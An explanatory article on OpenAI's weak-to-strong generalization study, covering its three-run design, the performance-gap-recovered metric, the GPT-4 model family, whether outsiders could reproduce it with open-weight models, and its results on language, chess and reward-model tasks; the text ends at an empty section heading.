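# OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization study and whether it needed in-house frontier models

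## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and how is it measured?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger AI model, trained on a weaker model's labels, performs better than the weaker model. The term comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) finetuned large language models on labels from much smaller ones and measured how far the large models outperformed the small ones. They meant the experiment as a stand-in for a problem they expected people to face later, when AI systems become more capable than the people who train them. OpenAI announced the work in *Weak-to-strong generalization* on 14 December 2023. The peer-reviewed version (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) appeared in July 2024 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

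### How developers train language models

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It produces a passage by repeating this prediction, one token at a time (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). In pretraining, developers run the model over text, often trillions of tokens of it, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Lambert calls it "glorified autocomplete" and gives the example of a base model that received the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, supplied the name, then continued on to the governor of Florida.

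Finetuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a particular task. Each training example has a label, which is the answer the model should give, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. Researchers often call correct labels "ground truth".

Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well as long as the people comparing answers can tell good ones from bad ones.

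### The problem OpenAI set itself

OpenAI doubted that people would always be able to tell whether an AI system was behaving as intended. In July 2023 it formed the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date and set a goal of solving the core technical problem within four years.

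Burns and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human rater would be a weak supervisor relative to this assistant, unable to reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether the assistant answers questions about the code honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. The rater could still label the outputs, but many of the labels would be wrong, and any reward model trained on them would learn the mistakes too.

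There are two broad responses. One, called scalable oversight, is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by giving human raters AI assistants that find flaws in an answer. The other, weak-to-strong generalization, is to accept that the labels will be imperfect and look for training methods that get the stronger system to generalize correctly from them anyway. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* describes these as two orthogonal approaches to the same problem. Leike expected to need both, and his post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* lists several ways to combine them, such as collecting preferences from people with AI assistance and then training a strong reward model to generalize from those preferences.

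Neither approach is easy to test in advance. In his 2023 talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, given a few days before the paper came out, lead author Collin Burns pointed out that superhuman models did not yet exist, and that researchers would not know how to measure their alignment even if they did. Earlier work had mostly either studied the future problem in theory or run experiments in which people supervised models they could still understand.

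### A small model in place of the human

The team studied this problem on a smaller scale by having a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for a human supervising a more capable model. The supervisor is still the less capable party, but researchers already have the correct answers to the tasks, so they can grade the result. Using a model as the supervisor also removes the need for human labelers, which makes each experiment quick to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same substitution, with a weak model standing in for humans and a strong one for the systems they may have to oversee.

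Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. A small model's errors may differ in kind from a person's. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their errors, because much of their training text comes from people. The large models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting what smaller models say. They may therefore have been less likely to copy their supervisors than future models will be.

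### The three training runs

The experiment needs a task with known answers. Many of the tasks Burns and colleagues chose were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. For these tasks, they split the training examples in half and kept a separate test set for scoring.

The first run creates the weak supervisor. Researchers finetune a small pretrained model on the first half of the examples, using the correct labels. Its score on the test set is the weak performance. The model then predicts answers for the second half, which it has never trained on, and these predictions are the weak labels.

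In the second run, Burns and colleagues finetune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half of the data, using the weak labels in place of the correct ones. In the simplest version, which they call naive finetuning, they train with the ordinary loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and don't correct for mistakes in the labels.

The third run finetunes a fresh copy of the same large pretrained model on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. In the original script of OpenAI's released code, the ceiling model trains on the second half of the data, so it sees the same questions as the student and only the labels differ. A later script in the same release saves computation by using one set of models trained on correct labels as both supervisors and ceilings, so its ceiling models train on the first half instead.

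The split matters because a supervisor labeling its own training examples could reproduce some of the correct answers from memory. Its labels could then be better than its real ability, and the student would appear to generalize better than it did. Burns and colleagues also kept related examples, such as questions about the same passage, in the same half. Their chess experiment used the same kind of split, with 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing.

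On the yes-or-no tasks, the weak labels were probabilities. If the supervisor gave "yes" an 80% probability, the student was trained on 0.8 rather than a plain "yes", so the labels included some indication of where the supervisor's predictions were uncertain.

Later researchers have largely kept this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the same three steps as the usual pipeline. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also train the teacher and the student on separate data.

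### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues combine the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

In an invented example, a weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly. The large model reaches 90% when finetuned on correct labels, which is the ceiling, and 75% when it is the student, finetuned on the supervisor's labels. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor and 1 if it reached the ceiling.

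PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. In the same example, a student at 54% would have a PGR of −0.2. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that, in image-classification experiments with a shift between data sets, students scored below their supervisors for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

Dividing by the gap makes results comparable across pairs of models and tasks with very different scores, since a gain of 15 points is half of a 30-point gap but nearly all of a 16-point one. But it also hides the size of the gap. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling of 62% also give a PGR of 0.5, but one point of noise in the student's score would change that to 0 or 1. When the ceiling is no higher than the supervisor's score, there is no gap to recover, and OpenAI's plotting code omits the pair.

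Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to represent, intuitively, everything the strong model knows about the task, but it is actually the score from one finetuning procedure with one set of correct labels. If a better procedure raised the ceiling in the invented example from 90% to 95%, the PGR would drop from 0.5 to about 0.43 without any change in the student.

Both the ceiling and the scoring require correct labels, which will be missing in the cases the research is meant for. Researchers can therefore measure PGR only on tasks where they don't need a weak supervisor, and must hope that a method that does well there will also work where those labels are missing. Leike called this a "leap of faith" and did not much like it. He suggested that weak-to-strong training might instead serve as a check on systems that developers had trained in other ways.

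### Imitation and elicitation

A PGR above zero is surprising, because the second run trains the student to reproduce the weak labels, including the wrong ones. A student that did this perfectly would give the supervisor's answer to every question and get the supervisor's score, for a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues note that naive finetuning on unlimited data should lead to this outcome. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also calls it counterintuitive that a strong model trained to fit weak labels does more than imitate them.

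The reason to expect a gain is that a large base model has already learned much that bears on the task during pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The model then doesn't have to learn the skill from the weak labels, which only have to indicate which of its existing abilities the task calls for. Burns and colleagues call drawing out an existing ability elicitation. Suppose a small model has sorted film reviews into favorable and unfavorable, with many mistakes. Whether the reviewer liked the film may still be the distinction that best accounts for the labels as a whole, and a large model that picks up on it can get reviews right that the small model got wrong.

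Whether the student copies the supervisor's mistakes or generalizes beyond them depends partly on what those mistakes are. Random errors have no pattern to learn, but if the supervisor marks every long answer as correct, the student can learn that rule and repeat it. Researchers can look for copying directly by counting how often the student and supervisor agree. The student can outscore the supervisor only if they disagree on some questions. In the invented example, the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 test questions and the student on 75, so the student must be right on at least 15 that the supervisor gets wrong.

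Burns said in the talk that he had conflicting intuitions about how the experiment would go. The results fell in between, with students usually beating their supervisors but falling well short of the ceiling.

### Frontier and open-weight models

If weak labels mainly bring out what a model learned in pretraining, the choice of large model could matter a great deal. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Companies often keep the parameters of such models private and let outsiders use the models only through a product or a paid interface. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so anyone with the hardware can finetune it. The distinction matters for this experiment because all three of its runs change a model's parameters.

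This distinction also shifts with time. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If only a model's developer can finetune it at first, an equally capable model may be available to download soon afterwards.

OpenAI ran its study on an unreleased family of models up to GPT-4, which was then at the frontier. But Burns and colleagues list as an advantage of their setup that it works with any pair of weak and strong models, "not requiring access to expensive state-of-the-art models". Neither the three runs nor the formula for PGR requires models of a particular size. The findings could still depend on size, for example if abilities are easier to elicit from a very capable student, or if a correction that helps when the gap between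 the two models is wide does nothing when it is narrow.

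## Which models did OpenAI use, and could outsiders have matched them?

The language models in OpenAI's study were all unreleased base models from what Burns and colleagues call the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. They state in the paper's first footnote that this series leaves out the models known as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although summaries often say that the study ran from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

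The mistake probably comes from the paper's labels. Its weakest supervisor is "GPT-2-level", meaning a small member of the GPT-4 family that is comparable to GPT-2. Its headline reward-model result did not involve OpenAI's largest model, since the student is "3.5-level", meaning comparable to GPT-3.5. This second label is easy to overlook because the paper presents that result beside its two other headline results, for a language task and chess puzzles, which both use GPT-4 as the student.

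GPT-4, the largest model in the family, took roughly ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues give model sizes as fractions of GPT-4's compute, so readers can work out how much larger one model is than another, but not the absolute size of either.

### What a matched family controls for

If a student from one developer outscores a supervisor from another on science questions, the student may do better because it is larger. But its pretraining data may also have contained more science, more recent text, or the test questions. Using two models from one family, with the same data and basic design, removes most of these other explanations because the models differ mainly in scale.

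A matched family of models matters most for measuring trends. Burns and colleagues plot how the results change as the student grows under a fixed supervisor, and how they change with a larger supervisor. Within such a family, each step along these curves is a change in compute. With models from several developers, each step would also change the data and training recipe, and a bump in the curve might come from those differences rather than from size. A family with many sizes also includes the intermediate models the team needed for bootstrapping, an experiment in which each model's labels trained the next larger model.

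Chess shows why the shared data matters. GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games recorded as lists of moves, and OpenAI had kept only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Every model in the family could learn from the same games. A model from another developer might have seen far fewer of them, and would then do worse at chess puzzles than expected for its size.

Researchers outside OpenAI had already described what a good model family for scientific work would look like. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models in eight sizes, all trained on the same public text in the same order. They kept the design uniform even where this went against common practice. For instance, every model processed about two million tokens per training step, although developers usually use smaller batches for small models. Burns and colleagues claim less uniformity for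 the GPT-4 family. They say in a footnote that the models share a dataset and a general architecture, but they don't mention how many tokens each model trained on or the order of the text.

### Public tasks and private data

Most of the tasks were public. Burns and colleagues list 22 language datasets, with their original sources, on subjects such as ethics, common sense, reading comprehension and tweet sentiment. They converted them all to the yes-or-no format and balanced the two classes so that random guessing would score 50%.

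The paper describes the training in enough detail that anyone with a suitable model and its parameters could repeat it. For the language tasks, the team replaced each model's last layer, which normally scores every possible next token, with a small layer that gives two scores. They then finetuned the model for two passes over the data, 32 examples at a time.

The chess puzzles were also public and come from the puzzle database published by the chess website lichess.org. The model receives the moves that led to the position and has to produce the best next move. An appendix adds a small image-classification experiment that uses only public models and data.

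The reward-model data was a private mixture of datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. So outsiders cannot repeat this experiment, however good their models are, though they can run a similar one on other preference data.

Burns and colleagues also replaced the names of the language datasets in their plots with randomly ordered numbers, citing confidentiality. This makes the study harder to check, even though the list of datasets is public. An outsider who repeats the experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions, can't tell which of OpenAI's 22 curves to compare the result with. Outsiders can compare only overall patterns and medians.

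### GPT-4 as the final test

GPT-4 had a smaller part in the research than the headline results suggest. While developing their methods, Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked the students' answers against the correct labels. Researchers who keep whatever scores best on such checks may end up with a method that works only for those models and datasets. To guard against this, the team used GPT-4 and many of the language datasets only for the final evaluation.

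OpenAI's researchers tuned the settings of their methods on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets. That leaves 14 for the final test, although a footnote in the main text gives the held-back share as "about half". The plots label the eight only as numbers 5 to 12, so outsiders do not know which datasets the researchers used for tuning.

In much of the early work, the team used linear probes instead of finetuning. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model's own parameters stay fixed, which makes it much faster to train than the model itself. Burns and colleagues report that probes gave lower scores than finetuning but showed similar trends. Their first good results with bootstrapping and the confidence loss came from experiments with probes. However, probe results did not always hold in finetuning. Two simpler ways of rewarding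 confident predictions also looked helpful with probes, but in finetuning they generally did worse than the version the team chose.

At least one setting depended on model size. The confidence loss has a weight that controls how much the student's training relies on its own predictions rather than the weak labels. The team let this weight rise to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. If the largest students included GPT-4, then GPT-4 was a valid holdout only if the team chose 0.75 before seeing its results.

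OpenAI searched for methods on models smaller than GPT-4, partly with a technique that needs little computing power. Outsiders could also have tuned their methods on small models and saved their largest one for the end, but that model would have been much less capable than GPT-4. It's also unclear how small OpenAI's development models were, since a model trained with a hundredth of GPT-4's compute could still have been larger than most models outsiders could download.

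### How long were the open families?

Researchers usually estimate pretraining compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that a model needs to process a token, plus about four more in training to work out how each parameter should change. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) describe the formula in *DataDecide* as a simplifying assumption used in most scaling research.

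The formula works well enough for comparing models. The largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight family, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

A model family's range is the compute of its largest model divided by that of its smallest, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the ratio depends only on parameter counts. The largest has 12 billion parameters and the smallest 70 million, a ratio of about 170, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the parameters that only convert tokens into and out of the model's internal format. These make up most of the smallest model, and without them the range is 2.8 orders, still far short of seven orders.

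Meta's OPT family, which predates Pythia by a year, spans a wider range of training compute. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) designed it to roughly match the sizes and performance of GPT-3. Its models have from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were also trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their training compute spans 3.1 orders of magnitude. But Meta made only the models up to 66 billion parameters freely available and gave researchers the largest one on request. Without that model, the range is 2.7 orders of magnitude.

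A family can also cover more compute without a wider range of parameters if its larger models train on more data. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their smallest model has 111 million parameters and trained on 2.2 billion tokens, and their largest has 13 billion and trained on 257 billion. Parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of about 117, so compute grows by a factor of nearly 14,000, or 4.1 orders of magnitude. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, covering seven orders would take a roughly 3,000-fold range of parameters, such as from 100 million to a little over 300 billion.

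Newer model families tend to span a narrower range of training compute. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) introduced seven open base models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The pretraining dataset had 18 trillion tokens. If every size trained on all of it, the family spans 2.2 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.7 for the three sizes of Llama 3.1. The table gives estimates for all of these families and for the models that Magnusson and colleagues trained to study pretraining data.

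| Family | Year | Smallest model | Compute (FLOPs) | Largest model | Compute (FLOPs) | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2022 | 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.1 |
| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 12 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.2 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | 111 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 13 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
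| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 0.5 billion | 5.4 × 10²² | 72 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 |
| DataDecide | 2025 | 4 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 |

The newer families span a narrower range of compute because developers now train even their small models on enormous amounts of text. The smallest Qwen2.5 model used about two and a half times as much compute as the largest Pythia model. *UberWeb* (2026), which applies the same formula to several open models, puts the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the next generation, at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 used. Families like these have strong students but no model near the bottom of OpenAI's range that could serve as a very weak supervisor.

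None of the six families spans close to seven orders of magnitude, and neither do several well-known closed families. According to the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 series spanned 3.1 orders and Google's LaMDA series 5.2. The GPT-4 family's range was unusually wide even among companies that trained frontier models.

### Combining models from different families

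An outsider who mainly wants a large gap between supervisor and student can take the two models from different families. The obvious pair is the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and the largest Llama 3.1. The gap in training compute depends on how much text GPT-2 trained on. With 10 billion tokens, it would have used 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which is 6.7 orders of magnitude less than Llama used. With 100 billion tokens, the gap would be 5.7 orders of magnitude.

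The smallest Cerebras-GPT model is a better-documented substitute of about the same size, because Dey and colleagues published its token count. It was trained with 7.4 orders of magnitude less compute than the largest Llama 3.1. Since July 2024, outsiders have therefore been able to assemble a pair of models as far apart in training compute as the smallest and largest models in OpenAI's family.

Outsiders could not have matched OpenAI's models when the study was published in December 2023. The timeline of open-weight releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists four for that year: LLaMA, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, using about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Its training compute was 5.7 orders of magnitude greater than that of the smallest Cerebras-GPT. This gap is closer to OpenAI's range than that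 of any single open family, but still short by a factor of about 20.

Mixing model families is a drawback for some purposes, but researchers can still calculate the PGR for a mixed pair. They can also compare two training methods fairly, because both use the same supervisor and student. If the confidence loss beats naive finetuning on such a pair, the mismatch between the families does not explain the difference.

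Off-the-shelf models make it harder to say why the student beat its supervisor, or how the result would change with size, because they "vary simultaneously in data, optimizer, and modeling decisions", as Magnusson and colleagues put it. Cerebras-GPT trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Llama 3.1 trained on about 7,000 times as many tokens as the smallest Cerebras-GPT, from a newer collection in which a quarter of the tokens were mathematics and reasoning and 17% were code. A Llama student might correct a Cerebras-GPT supervisor because the student is larger, or because its data covered the subject and the supervisor's did not.

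Compute is also a poor measure of ability across families. On the seven common benchmarks listed in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from the Allen Institute for AI averages 74.8%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averages 72.0%, although it used about twice as much compute. More compute almost always means a better model within one family, but a gap of seven orders of magnitude between models from different families may not mean the same difference in ability as it did in OpenAI's experiment.

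Using a single model family does not solve every problem either. The Qwen Team generated part of Qwen2.5's pretraining data with earlier Qwen models, some of which had 72 billion parameters. If the smallest Qwen2.5 base model trained on the same mixture, it learned partly from text that a much stronger model generated, which makes it a less natural stand-in for an unaided weak supervisor.

### When outsiders got a student as strong as GPT-4

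In December 2023, no open-weight model matched GPT-4. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared that year's models on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. Llama 2 70B, the best widely used open model that summer, scored 39.9, well behind even GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. The student in OpenAI's reward-model result was at the level of GPT-3.5.

This changed within about a year. Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the same month OpenAI's study appeared at ICML. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares the model with a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 16 benchmarks, and Llama scored higher on 14. On mathematics competition questions, for instance, Llama scored 73.8% and GPT-4 scored 64.5%.

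These are the developer's own tests. SemiAnalysis credits Llama 3.1 only with closing the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and says open models caught up with the frontier in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. GPT-4o was newer than the GPT-4 in OpenAI's study, and it beat the January 2024 version of GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks in Meta's comparison. By either account, outsiders could download a model at least roughly equal to the GPT-4 of 2023 by the end of 2024.

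Outsiders can now download much better models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337 on a combined index of benchmarks. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and an earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Raschka adds that companies may have reached that level sooner with unreleased models, so open models could be further behind what a frontier laboratory can use internally.

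Other estimates of the delay are longer. The research organization Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private figure may be the better guide to real ability. Even with a ten-month delay, today's open models would be far ahead of a model from March 2023.

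Most of these comparisons test finished assistants, whereas OpenAI's experiment starts from base models, which open-weight releases do not have to include. Meta published the base version of its 405-billion-parameter model, and the Qwen Team published base versions of all seven sizes of Qwen2.5.

Running such an experiment also takes a lot of hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up about 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of ten of the 80-gigabyte processors that Zhang and colleagues used to train OPT. Finetuning all of its parameters takes several times as much memory. A university group may be able to download a student model of this size but not train it.

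### Building a longer series

A strong student model does not come with a long series of smaller models from the same family, but the missing models are small and take little compute to train. If each model in a series uses a tenth of the compute of the next one up, all the models below the largest together use about a ninth as much compute as the largest.

The OLMo 2 family shows how this might work. It has models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and code along with the weights. By the formula, the largest model used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model using seven orders of magnitude less compute would have about 31 million parameters. An outsider could extend the family down to that size by adding five models, one for each order of magnitude from 10²¹ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Together they would take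 roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train the 32-billion-parameter model. As a precedent, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 small models in 14 sizes, using an existing OLMo procedure to choose settings for each size.

Such a series would be as long as OpenAI's but would start and end at lower levels of compute. Its smallest model would use less than a tenth of the compute of the smallest Cerebras-GPT and might be too weak to produce useful labels. Magnusson and colleagues report that models of up to 1 billion parameters did no better than a trivial baseline on BoolQ, one of OpenAI's 22 datasets, although they tested the models without finetuning them. The largest model in the series, the 32-billion-parameter student, used about one thirty-third of the compute of the largest Llama 3.1.

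A series that starts near GPT-2's level and extends upward by seven orders of magnitude in training compute needs a much larger model at the top. If the series started with the smallest Cerebras-GPT, the top model would need about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, twice what the largest Qwen2.5 used and less than half of what the largest Llama 3.1 used. So open-weight models of the right size exist, but to make properly matched smaller versions of them, outsiders would also need the original training data, which is rarely available. None of the 16 notable open releases reviewed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its data.

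## How much did students gain from weak labels alone?

With naive finetuning, students outscored their supervisors at almost every combination of sizes that Burns and colleagues tried. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered over half of the performance gap, but on the preference data for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

Some of this difference could come from how the students were trained rather than from the tasks. On the language tasks, students made at most two passes over the data, and the team used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. Chess students made five passes and reward models made one, both without early stopping. The chess labels were also single moves, without the probabilities that the other weak labels included.

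### Language tasks

The language results are medians over the 22 datasets. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size. It exceeded 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than a very weak supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

Larger students have higher ceilings, so accuracy has to rise with student size just to keep the PGR constant. If a supervisor scores 60%, a student with a ceiling of 70% needs to score 63% for a PGR of 30%, but a student with a ceiling of 90% needs 69%. On the language tasks, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was wider for larger students, and they also recovered a larger share of it.

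The paper gives two figures for its best-known pair of models. According to the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The passage on the confidence loss gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. These appear to be the same pair, because the confidence loss raises the result to nearly 80% in both passages. An appendix also puts the naive result at around 0.2, so 25% looks like the better figure. The 2024 version of the paper still contains both figures.

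Results also varied widely between datasets, which the median doesn't show. On some, larger models eventually did worse even when trained on correct labels. Plotted accuracy runs from 84% to 98% for one dataset and from 50% to 70% for another.

### Chess puzzles

In chess, students of the smallest supervisors had a PGR close to zero, and their accuracy barely changed with student size. PGR was much higher with larger supervisors, exceeding 40% when the student was not much larger than the supervisor.

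For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. Larger models solved more puzzles when trained on correct moves, but their advantage was much smaller when they were trained on a weak model's moves. Burns and colleagues add that the accuracy curves bend downward, so a large enough student might solve fewer puzzles than a smaller one.

The models had seen chess games in pretraining, so they could attempt the puzzles without finetuning, and larger models did better. When the supervisor was much weaker, training on its labels made some students worse at the puzzles than they had been before finetuning. PGR doesn't show this, because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling. A student that got worse can still have a positive PGR if it beats a very poor supervisor.

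### Preference data

Each example in the reward-model data has a conversation and two possible replies. The model scores each reply, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The supervisor's probabilities are the weak labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the same three-model design to reward models.

Students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap (PGR). PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in compute, and larger students did not do clearly better. The plot of these results covers only accuracies from 60% to 72%, so a PGR of 10% is a gain of about one percentage point at most.

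Reward modeling is the setting closest to how developers train assistants, since RLHF uses human judgements to train reward models. In 2023, Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the 2024 version, they changed "will likely" to "may". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the result comes from one private mixture of data and the team measured only the accuracy of the reward models, without using them to train an assistant.

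Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward-model results as an open question. In the 2024 version, they suggest that base models may not naturally represent which of two replies a person would prefer, which could explain the difference.

### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

Overfitting usually means that a model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new ones, which tends to happen after several passes over the same data. A student in this experiment can also overfit within a single pass, by learning the kinds of mistakes its supervisor makes and repeating them on new questions.

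Burns and colleagues scored students against correct labels throughout training. On the reward-model task, students only slightly larger than their supervisors typically kept improving. Much larger students often improved at first, but their accuracy began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The researchers saw the same decline on the language tasks.

The team compared each student's final score with its best score at any point in training. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for language tasks. These figures are probably a little high, because scores fluctuate during training and the highest of many measurements is partly luck. The team acknowledges this in a footnote.

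Developers could not stop training at the best moment on the problem the research is meant for, because finding that moment requires correct labels. If they had enough of those, they could train on them directly. They could instead stop when the student best matches held-out weak labels, but that match may keep improving as the student learns its supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping this way left PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the best possible point, and about 15 points lower for pairs with a large gap.

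A set of reliable labels too small to train on might still be enough to choose when to stop training. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, argues that people supervising superhuman models would need such a "validation set" anyway, to check whether a model had generalized as they intended.

This kind of overfitting does not require a frontier model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a small neural network with plenty of data. The student beats its supervisor early in training, and stopping in time preserves the gain. Adding more weak labels can also hurt. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which adding examples labeled by a weaker language model eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger.

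Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, blame overfitting for two open-weight model families' poor results on mathematics questions. The supervisors were ready-made chat models that wrote answers for the students to learn from. With an 8-billion-parameter supervisor, Llama 3 70B recovered 7% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on grade-school problems and 36% on harder ones. With a 7-billion-parameter supervisor, DeepSeek 67B recovered 51% and 66%. The 7% is less informative than it looks because the gap was under six percentage points, compared with about 27 for DeepSeek on the same problems.

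### How often students agreed with their supervisors

With naive finetuning, agreement between student and supervisor on the test set was consistently high in all three settings, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When that happens, the two models must share some mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions and the student gives the same answer on 80, at least 20 of the shared answers are wrong. The student may not have copied all of these mistakes, since both models can get a hard question wrong independently.

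In all three settings, larger students agreed with their supervisors less, and on language tasks agreement fell most on the questions that the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues had expected larger students to be better at imitation, because a model with more capacity should fit any set of labels more easily.

On yes-or-no questions, part of this finding follows from larger students being more accurate. A student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right, so less agreement with the supervisor's mistakes means higher accuracy on those questions. Surprisingly, the larger students achieved this by doing worse at predicting the weak labels, the task they were trained on. The team also found this decline when it measured the loss instead of counting matching answers.

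Chess is different because a position usually allows many moves. A student can reject its supervisor's bad move and choose another bad one, so its agreement with the supervisor can fall without any gain in accuracy.

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited finetuning data. They point to earlier studies in which models struggled to match another model's predictions despite having the capacity to. EleutherAI's interpretation is that pretraining gives the student a prior in favor of the correct answers. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules, which produced them, than for the correct answers, but a modest amount of finetuning may not overcome that prior.

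*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) links the two measurements in theory, with a student gaining more the more it disagrees with its supervisor. The chess example shows that this cannot hold for every kind of disagreement. Copying may also stop declining in future systems, which will probably be better at predicting their human supervisors.

The students had also learned more than their answers showed. On a subset of the language tasks, the team used correct labels to train linear probes on a model's final activations. Probes on the original base model averaged 72% accuracy, and full finetuning on correct labels averaged 82%. Probes on a model first finetuned on weak labels averaged 78%, noticeably better than that model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, though extracting them still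 required correct labels.

### Was finetuning necessary?

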